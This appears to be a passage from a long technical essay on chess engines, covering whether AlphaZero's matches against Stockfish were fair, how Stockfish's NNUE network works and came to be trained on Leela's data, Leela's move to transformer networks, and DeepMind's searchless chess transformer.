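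Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed all the signs of look-ahead, but its last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over the sacrifices that would have won. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

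These causal tests covered only one network, but the finding usefully corrects Kasparov's remark that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" because the program taught itself. Leela's network also learned from self-play but picked up a bias. A rating would barely reveal this bias, since the full engine finds the winning moves again when it has enough time to search.

The experiment depended on knowing the right answer. A program can prove that a short checkmate is forced, but for most positions researchers have to rely on a strong engine's evaluations. *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models, uses Stockfish to rank every legal move and counts the best three as top moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also uses an engine as its reference, but warns that engines are not ground truth because chess remains unsolved. Stockfish's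 errors matter little when it is used to judge a much weaker player, but far more when the player is nearly as good as Stockfish.

Chess can also test AI systems that write software. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes how a coding agent can check a chess engine it has written. The agent compares the engine's counts of possible move sequences with published figures, checks that it plays only legal moves, and rates it by having it play games.

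*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classifies 84 recent chess studies of people, engines and language models. Playing strength is one of the ten kinds of evaluation it checks for, and it does not treat good moves alone as evidence of planning. Most of the research deals with judging positions and choosing moves, and much less of it with explicit planning or explanation. Using chess this way is close to what AI researchers originally meant by calling it their fruit fly, which Ensmenger describes as a simple, familiar system for learning about more complex ones. Most of these experiments don't involve the competitions between programs that McCarthy complained about.

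### Where the views part

Romstad and Camacho-Collados would need to know what counts as equal conditions before accepting a match as a test of methods. Giving both engines the same processor favours whichever one was designed for it. Matching them by hardware price or electricity use could produce a different winner. Developers who test a single change mostly avoid this problem, because they can run both versions on the same machine.

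What Stockfish's titles show about AI progress also depends on how much Stockfish and Leela still differ. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) notes that Stockfish 18 scores positions with a neural network. Its matches with Leela therefore no longer test handwritten scoring rules against learned ones. If each engine has adopted the other's methods, Stockfish's titles can't count as evidence against learning.

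Even a fair match does little to separate the best engines if they draw nearly every game. Puzzles have a similar limit. The strongest network that Monroe and colleagues tested without search solved 97.2% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles, and they suggest that researchers may need new measures. Chess could remain useful for comparing weaker programs long after the best ones score too closely to rank.

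The views differ most on whether strength at chess predicts ability at anything else. In 2018 Silver and colleagues presented AlphaZero as a step towards systems that can cope with new situations, while admitting that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly. Monroe and colleagues say that their way of relating squares is specialised to chess and may help only where geometry is central. If improvements in chess engines regularly lead to improvements elsewhere, Campbell called the chapter closed too early. Otherwise, chess can still be a good place to test ideas, but a higher rating will show little more than that an engine has become better at chess.

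## Whether AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish were a fair test

DeepMind ran two main matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In the first, announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that DeepMind had set Stockfish up badly. DeepMind then ran a match ten times as long, with better settings for Stockfish, and published the result in Science in December 2018. AlphaZero won again, with a rating lead about half as large.

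### The December 2017 match

Both programs had exactly one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish 8 ran 64 threads (parallel streams of work) and had a hash table, which stores positions it has already examined. Silver and colleagues give the table's size as 1 gigabyte (GB) in their preprint, but the news site ChessBase later reported 32 megabytes (MB). The smaller figure may come from confusion with the 32 GB that Stockfish had in the second match.

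AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100. Running the Elo formula backwards turns a score E into a rating gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

AlphaZero's average score of 0.64 per game against Stockfish corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points. If the games were independent, the 95% range for the true gap would be about 68 to 134 points.

The 100 games in the match probably weren't independent. Every game began from the normal starting position, and AlphaZero varied its play very little. AlphaZero had White in eight of the ten games DeepMind published. Six of those eight were Queen's Indian Defences, and three of those six had reached the same position by White's 11th move. DeepMind picked these games, so the other 90 may have been more varied. Still, if Stockfish repeatedly made mistakes in one opening, a single weakness could account for several of its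 losses.

### What the settings could have cost Stockfish

Silver and colleagues wrote that they had chosen settings to match tournament conditions. In a statement that Doggers published, Stockfish author Tord Romstad disagreed, objecting to the fixed time per move, the small hash table, the untested number of threads and the year-old version of the engine.

Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them. With a fixed minute for every move, it had to give an obvious recapture as much time as a decision that could settle the game. Romstad expected its strength to "suffer significantly", but he didn't say by how much. AlphaZero had spent about 40 milliseconds on each move in training, so The Register's suggestion that it was optimised for this kind of clock seems wrong. But AlphaZero had no elaborate time management to lose,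 so the fixed clock probably hurt Stockfish more.

Stockfish's 1 GB hash table caused the longest argument. Vincent Lejeune, in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a forum thread from December 2017, thought it should have had 64 to 128 GB. In the same thread, Gary Linscott, the Stockfish developer who started Leela, explained that each entry takes 10 bytes, so at 70 million positions a second Stockfish was writing 700 MB a second. It was constantly overwriting results it might need later in the same move, which Linscott called "a pretty serious error".

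H. G. Muller, another member, doubted that the error weakened Stockfish much. He replied in the same thread that a small table barely affects an engine's strength until the engine has to store about ten times more than the table can hold. After that, each halving of the table lowers the engine's rating by 5 to 8 Elo points. In one minute Stockfish would have to store about 40 times what its table could hold, which is two halvings past the threshold, so Muller estimated the loss at 10 to 16 points. He also asked whether anyone had measured it.

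Some hobbyists tested how much hash size affects Stockfish's results. In the thread *AlphaZero Chess test*, a member called fastgm reported 100 games between two copies of Stockfish 8, one with 16 GB of hash and the other with 512 MB. Both used 31 threads and a minute per move. The copy with more memory won 3 games, lost 1 and drew 96, for a score of 51 to 49.

That is a lead of 7 Elo points, but it rests on four decisive games. Four coin tosses split 3–1 or wider five times out of eight. The 95% range for the result runs from about 7 points in favour of the smaller table to about 20 points in favour of the larger one, which includes both zero and Muller's estimate. Even if the true gap was 7 points, fastgm would have needed about 400 games to distinguish it from zero. Milos, another member, added that 512 MB was too generous for fastgm's slower computer, and that 256 MB would have been closer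 to what Stockfish had against AlphaZero.

In *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, Kai Laskos reported a 1,000-game test of how much a small hash table weakens Stockfish. He estimated that 128 MB was ideal at three seconds per move on one thread, so he played Stockfish with that amount against Stockfish with 1 MB to reproduce the shortage in DeepMind's match. The version with the larger table won 189 games and lost 66, an advantage of 43 Elo points, plus or minus about 11. This is good evidence that a very small table can hurt Stockfish's play, but Laskos expected a smaller loss in DeepMind's match because engines benefit less from extra efficiency when they have more time and faster hardware.

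Another member, Jouni, got a similar 42-point gap in 200 games between tables of 64 MB and 1 MB. In a second test, with one second for every move, the smaller table seemed to do better, and Jouni concluded that a fixed time per move ruins Stockfish's search. The tests don't show this, because both copies of the engine had the same clock in each test and only the table size differed.

The thread count is the hardest of Romstad's objections to quantify. Threads repeat some of one another's work, and Stockfish's threads share results through the hash table, so the small table may have hurt Stockfish more with 64 threads than it would have with a few. But Stockfish won the 2016 TCEC Superfinal on 44 cores, so 64 threads was not a huge increase over what it had already run on.

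Lejeune wrote that Stockfish had already gained about 40 points since version 8. Not all of that gain would have carried over to games against AlphaZero. Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team, giving his personal opinion in *Alphazero news*, pointed out that an engine usually gains more against its own older versions than against other opponents.

Lejeune thought that correcting all the match conditions and giving Stockfish an opening book would be worth 100 rating points, enough to cancel AlphaZero's lead. Laskos tried to test the combined effect by using one copy of Stockfish as a stand-in for AlphaZero. He gave it 12 seconds per move against another copy with 3, and it won 19 games, lost 1 and drew 20. He then gave the weaker copy an opening book and tablebases, and let it divide the same total time among its moves as it chose. The stand-in then won 3 games, lost 2 and drew 35.

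This suggests that the settings matter a great deal in combination. But each match had only 40 games, and both players were Stockfish. Laskos thought the book exaggerated the effect because it was designed to beat Stockfish. So the 2017 conditions could well account for a large part of AlphaZero's 100-point lead. They could account for all of it only if nearly every handicap were at the top of its plausible range and AlphaZero gained nothing from better conditions of its own.

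### The 2018 rerun

In December 2017, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company could not comment on the criticisms while the work was under peer review. DeepMind later answered them with the new match.

| | December 2017 | 2018 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute for each move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
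| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's tablebases | none listed | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

Silver and colleagues copied Stockfish's settings from the 2016 TCEC Superfinal, and Lai confirmed in *Alphazero news* that the time control was the same too. This dealt with Romstad's complaints about the clock, the hash table and the threads. AlphaZero managed its own time crudely, spending a twentieth of what remained on each move, however hard the position was. It therefore spent nine minutes on the first move, about three and a half on the 21st and under a minute and a half on the 41st.

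The main match still used Stockfish 8, so DeepMind played another against the latest development version, from 13 January 2018, which was very close to Stockfish 9. The result was very similar, according to Lai, so the engine's age had made little difference.

In a further match, Stockfish had a strong opening book called Cerebellum and AlphaZero had none. The book always gave the same reply to the same position, so to avoid repeating games, AlphaZero chose its early moves at random from those it rated within one percentage point of the best. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaZero lost more games this way, but it still won the match.

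One member of the forum estimated from the paper's bar chart that using the opening book raised Stockfish's wins with White from about 1% to 9% and its losses from 4% to 18%. That would lower its score with White from about 48.5% to 45.5%. The book seemed to help with Black, so the overall result hardly changed. Lai guessed in *Alphazero news* that the book often led Stockfish into a line that was not very good.

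Laskos argued in *Alphazero news* that Stockfish should have chosen among varied book moves in this match, since all the variety came from AlphaZero, which stayed close to positions it knew from training. Lai answered that making AlphaZero play moves it considered slightly worse could only handicap it, and that people would have complained just as much if DeepMind had made Stockfish vary its openings. Lai is right that AlphaZero would be the one handicapped. But Laskos's main point stands, because thousands of games from a few similar openings show precisely how the engines compare in those openings, but not in others.

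The matches from prescribed openings are better evidence on this. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the 12 most common human openings. Forum members gave its result from the 2016 Superfinal openings as 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses. That is a score of 54.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 31 Elo points. Another estimate of the score, read off the bar chart, was nearer 57%.

Silver and colleagues call this a convincing win, which slightly overstates a result of 17 wins to 8. Many of these openings favour one side, though, which hides differences in strength. Lai gave the extreme example of one side starting every game with a 95% chance of winning. If two engines take turns with the better side, they will finish almost level even if one is 500 points stronger.

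The prescribed openings also revealed weaknesses in AlphaZero. In one game, it followed a line of the French Defence that gave it an extra pawn but an exposed position, and Stockfish beat it in 22 moves. Lai wrote that AlphaZero often lost to "crazy and amazing tactics" that it searched too slowly to find.

Finally, DeepMind cut AlphaZero's thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, giving it 18 minutes for the game plus 1.5 seconds per move, and AlphaZero still came out ahead. Stockfish overtook it only when given 30 times as much time, according to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Colin McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, called the time-odds result "the clincher".

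The rerun thus addressed all four of Romstad's objections and largely addressed the one about the opening book. It shows that AlphaZero on four TPUs was stronger than Stockfish 8 on 44 cores, by a margin too large for the settings to explain.

### How large the lead was

AlphaZero scored 574.5 out of 1,000 in the rerun. The Elo formula converts that to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52 Elo points, with a 95% range of about 44 to 60 if the games are treated as independent. ChessBase reported +104, twice the correct figure. That lead would have required a score of about 645.

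The fall from 100 points to 52 partly supports the critics. Romstad had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws did rise, from 72% to 84%. But games with more thinking time tend to produce more draws whatever the settings, and DeepMind was also using an updated AlphaZero, so the scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

The gap was smaller mainly because so many games were drawn. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner. With 83.9% draws, even an engine that won all the other games would lead by only about 56 Elo points, and AlphaZero led by 52. Better conditions helped Stockfish draw more often, but it still almost never won from the normal starting position.

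### TPUs against ordinary processors

The two programs ran on different kinds of chip in both matches. Jose Camacho-Collados, the AI researcher and chess master, pointed out in The Register that engines in TCEC played on the same processor. That standard would not have worked here, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. In the rerun, AlphaZero's machine also had 44 ordinary cores, but Lai wrote in *Alphazero news* that most of them sat idle, and joked that by the same logic one could say Stockfish had four TPUs too, though that would be "a bit cheesy".

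Some early complaints overstated the difference in hardware. Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. AlphaZero had trained on thousands of chips, but it played on one machine, and Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, which was faster than it could run on any laptop of the time.

There is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of hardware, and different measures give very different results. Stockfish had a thousandfold advantage in positions searched, but the two machines were much closer in price. Silver and colleagues compare a first-generation TPU with the Titan V, a powerful graphics card, but warn that the designs are "not directly comparable". ChessBase noted that a $1,200 card performed almost as well as the Titan V. Four of those would cost $4,800, broadly in line with the price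 of a server with two 22-core processors.

AlphaZero had a large advantage in arithmetic. Its network needed more than 80 trillion multiplications a second, while Stockfish's 44 cores, at 2.2 billion cycles a second each, ran about 97 billion cycles a second in total. To match AlphaZero, each core would have needed to do over 800 multiplications per cycle. Cores of that type can do perhaps 16 to 32, so AlphaZero's chips did roughly 25 to 50 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish's could.

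The time-odds matches help answer the objection about hardware, although DeepMind presented them as evidence of efficient search. AlphaZero searches until its time runs out, so giving it a tenth of the time has the same effect as making its chips ten times slower, and it still beat Stockfish 8 under that handicap. This is more than enough to answer the objection if you compare the machines by price, but not if you compare them by how much arithmetic they can do. A fair handicap would then be around 30 to 1, the odds at which Stockfish came out ahead. However, arithmetic is a harsh measure for a program designed for chips that do a lot of it for their price.

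Neither match counted the computing used to train AlphaZero. The Register reported Camacho-Collados's estimate that the training was equivalent to about two years of work by a single TPU, which fits the time AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish but not the whole run. Stockfish's developers had also used a great deal of computing before the match. One forum member estimated that they had tested their changes in hundreds of millions of games, several times as many as AlphaZero played in training. Leaving out preparation is reasonable if the question is which finished program plays better, but it matters much more for claims about how little computing AlphaZero needed to learn. Romstad called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading for that reason.

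### What outsiders could not check

For a year, outsiders had only the ten wins from the first match to study. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) called the preprint "sketchy", and its author could not tell how the result affected his own estimates of chess ratings. After the rerun, DeepMind released 210 more games: 110 from the main match and 100 from the Superfinal openings. It did not publish the other 890 games of the main match or any of the games against the newer Stockfish, against Stockfish with an opening book, or at time odds.

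These gaps matter most for the match with the opening book, because readers could use the games to check whether Stockfish kept playing the same bad line. Lai said that the team and the reviewers had selected the data that supported the paper's main claims, and that releasing more was "above my pay grade". He could not remember how many games the extra matches had included, only that there were more than enough for the results to be statistically significant.

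Whatever the exact score, the published games suggest that AlphaZero evaluated some positions more accurately than Stockfish did. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that Stockfish would often rate its position as fine for 20 moves before it suddenly collapsed. One forum member in *Alphazero news* thought these losses looked very different from defeats by a similar engine on faster hardware. Because DeepMind picked many of these games, they can show that such positions exist but not how common they are.

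DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in an open event, where an independent organiser would have set the conditions and published every game. It also never released the program, so nobody else could repeat the matches or try it against a newer opponent. Stockfish 10 had come out shortly before the Science paper, and McGourty thought it might do better. Laskos guessed that Stockfish 10 and AlphaZero would be closely matched. Lai declined to speculate, and added that AlphaZero had also changed since the version in the paper.

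## How Stockfish and Leela came to share methods and data

DeepMind never published a match between AlphaZero and a version of Stockfish newer than January 2018, so later comparisons of the two approaches used Leela instead. At first Leela differed from Stockfish as sharply as AlphaZero had. Leela scored positions with a large neural network, while Stockfish used a formula its developers had written. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to Stockfish, and since June 2021 they have trained it partly on Leela's data.

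### A network small enough for Stockfish

Stockfish's network is an NNUE, an abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) proposed the design for shogi. At the time, most leading shogi programs scored a position by adding up weights for the three-piece arrangements on the board. After a move, a program only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. But a sum cannot express that an arrangement is useful in one situation and worthless in another. Neural networks can, but the ones shogi programmers had borrowed from Go needed graphics processors, and none except AlphaZero had reached the top level. Nasu wanted a network that a program could update with almost as little computation as the sum.

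cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the first version that Stockfish used. The network views the board twice, once from each player's side. From White's side, each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each player) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 combinations. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. At most 30 inputs can be 1 at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

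Every input has its own list of 256 weights. The first layer adds the lists of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 totals for each side, and the engine keeps these totals in memory.

A smaller example, with two weights per list instead of 256, shows why a move is cheap. Suppose White's totals are (10, 4). The list for a knight on f3, with the king on g1, is (3, −1), and the list for a knight on e5 is (5, 2). When the knight goes from f3 to e5, the engine calculates

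(10, 4) − (3, −1) + (5, 2) = (12, 7).

If the knight captures a pawn on e5 whose list is (−2, 1), the engine also subtracts that list and gets (14, 6). It doesn't have to process any other piece, so for each side an ordinary move takes two additions or subtractions of lists and a capture takes three, compared with up to 30 additions to build the totals from scratch. When a king moves, the engine has to add up that side's lists again, because every input on that side includes the king's square.

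The network then replaces negative totals with 0 and caps large ones at a maximum. A total can stay at 0 until several pieces together push it above zero, so the effect of one piece can depend on where the others are, which is impossible in a plain sum. The 512 resulting numbers (256 for each side) go through three more layers, with 32, 32 and 1 outputs, and the final output is the score.

Those later layers are small because they have to be calculated in full every time. They take 17,440 multiplications, while a network of AlphaGo Zero's size needs roughly 80,000 times as many.

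NNUE's design suits alpha-beta search for two reasons. Stockfish explores by making a move, looking further, and taking the move back, so nearly every position it scores is one move away from a position whose totals it already has. It also needs each score immediately, because the score of one reply can determine whether it needs to examine the next. Graphics processors are most efficient when they evaluate many positions together, but an alpha-beta engine that waited to collect a large batch would miss many chances to skip work. Nasu designed NNUE to score one position at a time quickly on an ordinary processor. Leela's tree search handles batches better because it can gather positions from different parts of its tree.

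The network's inputs omit some information about the position, such as whether a player may still castle. cp4space points out that this does little harm, because Stockfish uses the network only for a quick estimate at the end of a deep search.

### From shogi to Stockfish

Nasu planned to release the code as an extension of YaneuraOu, an open-source shogi engine that the Chess Programming Wiki's *NNUE* page describes as an adaptation of Stockfish. Hisayori Noda, a programmer known as Nodchip, brought NNUE from shogi to Stockfish in 2019, according to the wiki. The chess version kept 64 unused inputs from shogi.

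Stockfish's developers added the network to the main program on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network beat the handwritten formula by 93 Elo points over 60,000 games on one thread and by 89 points over 40,000 games with more time and eight threads, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. By cp4space's figures, the network cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the loss.

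In September the developers released Stockfish 12 with the network on by default, but they kept the old formula for lopsided positions. The network was slower than the formula, so using it only where material was fairly balanced saved a lot of time, according to a 6 August note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020).

The first networks still depended on the handwritten formula because they learned from it. Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth using the formula, and training adjusted the network to predict the resulting scores. This is called distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger or slower one. The network could become better than the formula because searching ahead reveals things that the formula misses when it scores a position by itself. AlphaZero had similarly improved by learning from its own searches,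 but it had started from random play, whereas Stockfish's formula contained decades of human chess knowledge. The success of Stockfish 12 showed that a learned evaluation could beat a handwritten one in the same engine, but not that an engine could do without the handwritten one from the start.

The developers removed the formula in July 2023. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and they described it as probably the best of its kind, but by then it barely affected the results. In a forum thread titled *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a member ran Stockfish 16 without its network and judged that it still belonged among the top 15 engines. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) gives the developers' own tests, three runs of 100,000 games each, in which the version without the formula was weaker by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo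 points. The developers accepted this small loss so that they would no longer have to maintain the code.

The formula's one remaining advantage was speed, and the developers also hoped to match that with a faster, rougher network. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without handwritten evaluation, used a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. The developers removed the smaller network in version 19 because it misjudged some of those positions.

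### Leela's data in Stockfish's training

In early 2021, both projects promised in their release announcements to "join forces" on open-source engines and open data. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, nothing formal followed at first, but one of its writers thought that training an NNUE on Leela's games would make a good April Fools' joke. The resulting post, Leela Chess Zero's *Jumping on the NNUE bandwagon* (2021), announced "LcFiSh" and quoted a real TCEC rule of the time, that NNUE training data should come from "the unique engine's own search and/or eval code".

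Ten weeks later, Stockfish began in earnest to use a network trained on Leela's data. In *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela Chess Zero welcomed the news and pointed out that it had always published its data under an open licence so that anyone could use it.

The immediate gain was small. According to a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), the new network beat the previous one by 3.6 ± 3.3 points in 10,000 fast games and by 2.7 ± 2.4 points in 10,000 slower ones. The developers had forgotten to adjust the scale of Leela's scores, as they had done in an earlier attempt, so this was hardly the best result they could get from the data.

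The training data for Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish's developers called the freedom to combine them "essential for the progress made". They also enlarged the network and let it specialise in different phases of the game. Gary Linscott, who started Leela, helped to write the new training software.

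In a forum thread from March 2022, *Leela data worth +20 elo* (Schröder and Kappe, 2022), Dietrich Kappe reported that in a test by the Stockfish team, networks trained on both Leela's and Stockfish's data were about 20 Elo points stronger than networks trained on Stockfish's data alone. A lead of 20 points predicts a score of about 53%. This comparison is much more useful for judging the effect of Leela's data than the strength of a new release, which also reflects changes to the search and the network's design. But Kappe's report is second-hand and gives no margin of error.

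Ed Schröder, who has written chess engines since the 1980s, wondered in the same thread whether Leela had merely supplied more positions, which Stockfish then scored itself. In that case, Stockfish would owe little to Leela's judgement. The Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk replied that Leela's positions came with Leela's evaluations and that the network learned from these. He gave the formula for the score that the network had to predict:

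target = λ × evaluation + (1 − λ) × result.

If Leela expected a score of 0.70 from a position and the game ended in a draw (0.5), a λ of 0.8 would give a target of 0.66. The best λ for the mixed data was about 0.8, but it rose to 1 after the developers began to skip more of the positions where the evaluation and the result disagreed. At 1, the network learns to reproduce the evaluation alone.

The order of training also mattered. Sobczyk said that networks trained first on Stockfish's data and then on a mixture always did better than networks trained on the mixture from the start, and that the reason was "still a mystery". The 20-point gain from Leela's data may therefore not hold for other training methods. Kappe had tried mixing data from two of his own engines and had always got worse results.

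Leela's share has grown since then. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, used a training system that could handle over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For Stockfish 19, released that September, the developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them, whichever engine they originally came from. Stockfish's evaluation network is therefore trained to match Leela's scores, though its small size means it can only approximate them.

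Some people thought this should affect how testers treated Stockfish. In *Stockfish 14 release round the corner* (2021), a forum member quoted Graham Banks of CCRL as saying that the group would not test version 14 because of Leela's data. CCRL later changed its position, and its 2026 lists include Stockfish 18. In the 2022 thread, Schröder thought authors should build their networks from scratch. Kappe saw no reason for restrictions that hindered interesting work.

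Kappe's position makes sense for anyone who wants stronger chess engines, since discarding the best available data would only slow progress. Schröder's rule would make championships easier to interpret, because each result would better reflect one team's work. Today's top engines are stronger partly because their developers took Kappe's approach.

### Why Leela changed to transformers

Leela's networks have changed almost as much as Stockfish's evaluation. AlphaZero and the early versions of Leela used convolutional networks, in which each square repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress*, a post by Daniel Monroe, explains that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, in the opposite corner. As a result, Leela tended to miss ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined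 up behind one another.

A transformer removes this problem because it calculates a weight for every pair of squares, so information from h8 can reach a1 in a single step. The team adapted these weights to chess in two stages.

First they gave the network an adjustable number for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which it added to the weights in every position. This made the network play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed. Then they let the numbers change with the position. The network compresses the whole board into 256 numbers and uses them to generate a new set of 4,096 adjustments, so it can weaken the link between two distant squares when pawns block the way and strengthen it when the board is open. This made the network play as if it were another 50% larger and slowed it by about 10%.

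The post compares four transformers, BT1 to BT4, with T78, the team's strongest convolutional network. The ratings are for play without search, where the engine makes the move the network gives the highest probability.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo gain over T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | – |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | 13 |
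| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | 123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | 179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | 270 |

Switching to a transformer made Leela only as strong as T78, but with less than half the computation. Most of the gain in strength came afterwards. BT2 was 110 points stronger than BT1 and needed less computation, mainly because it could adapt the links between squares to the position. Doubling the size of the network for BT4 added another 91 points.

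The BT4 network had to learn how the pieces move, because nobody had programmed this in. The team looked at which squares influenced which others and found that most of the patterns matched the moves of a particular piece. The patterns weren't perfect. In one position, part of the network treated a knight on d4 as if it could move to f6.

A gain in play without search only partly carries over to the complete engine, because search corrects many of a weaker network's mistakes. Monroe and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two networks that match BT4 and T78 in size. Without search, the transformer was 278 points stronger. They then put each network into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The transformer led by 112, 111 and 105 points, each with a margin of error of 7.

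In these games, the convolutional network could examine about 20,000 positions a second, and the time limits allowed it 160,000 to 640,000 positions per game, so each side had a basic allowance of roughly 8 to 32 seconds per game. Both versions of Leela used the same search and hardware, so the test is convincing evidence that the new network made Leela much stronger. It can't show how much of the lead would remain at championship speed, where games last hours. Earlier networks of this kind had already helped Leela win three shorter TCEC events against fields that included Stockfish.

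### How far Leela has moved from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network improved in a continuous cycle of playing games and learning from them. Monroe and colleagues skipped playing the games, the part that takes the most computation, by training on stored games from an April 2024 run of Leela's self-play training. In those games, an earlier transformer had searched 600 positions for each move, and the new network learned to predict the results of those searches. The new network became stronger than the one that had produced the games.

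Initial experiments suggested that the type of network used to generate the stored games made almost no difference, provided the games were equally strong. This helps to explain why distillation works between engines as different as Leela and Stockfish, since a student network can learn from a teacher's good answers without resembling the teacher.

The two engines also learn from similar amounts of data. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained an earlier version of the design on 500 million of Leela's games with roughly 200 positions each, or about 100 billion positions in total. Stockfish's developers gave the same figure for version 18.

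Leela still learns without human games or a table of piece values, which was the more surprising part of AlphaZero's achievement. DeepMind had also used nearly the same network and settings for three games, but Leela's developers gave up that generality and spent years fitting their network to the geometry of a chessboard. They found that some techniques popular in language models, such as activating only part of the network for each input, made no noticeable difference in chess.

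Stockfish's developers have also been building chess knowledge into their network, though they started from a handwritten formula. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. People chose these features because they matter in chess, much as they once chose the formula's terms, but training now determines how much each one counts. Both teams therefore combine learned weights with a good deal of human design.

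### DeepMind's engine without search

DeepMind returned to chess with *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a large enough network could learn to play like Stockfish without searching. The team had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from ten million games that people had played on Lichess, allowing a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years.

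They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. To choose a move, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It cannot have relied on memory for most of its moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

The network achieved a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated only 2299, which shows how much a rating depends on the opponents. The network had learned a lot from Stockfish's searches, but Stockfish, at the setting that had supplied the scores, was rated 2713 against programs, about 400 points higher.

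Ruoss and colleagues wrote that Stockfish 16's network had learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human rules for evaluating positions. This was out of date, since the Stockfish 16 announcement mentions the "ongoing utilization of Leela's data". DeepMind's new network had therefore learned partly, and indirectly, from Leela, the open copy of DeepMind's own AlphaZero.

In 2026 Monroe and colleagues played this network against Leela's, still without search. In the table, "policy" means the program played the network's most probable move. "Value" means it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best, which takes about 20 times as much computation.

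| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's transformer, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela's transformer, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

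Leela's transformer was 75 points stronger than DeepMind's while using less than a fiftieth of the computation, and 167 points stronger when it also examined every move. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) had reported a similar ranking on puzzles two years earlier, although the Leela team had read DeepMind's scores off a chart.

Leela's chess-specific design cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the two networks also had different teachers and training positions. Leela's network took the previous seven positions as input along with the current one, while DeepMind's took only the current one. DeepMind also wanted to find out how far a fairly standard transformer could get, rather than build the strongest player for a given amount of computing. The comparison between Leela's own two networks is cleaner, but they differed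 in both design and training data.

None of these networks comes close to a full engine. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, an older Leela network was rated 2418 when it evaluated each legal move once and 2858 when it could search 400 positions, so even a very small search added 440 points. Despite what they now share, Leela and Stockfish both still depend heavily on search, and they search in different ways.

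### What a win for Stockfish now compares

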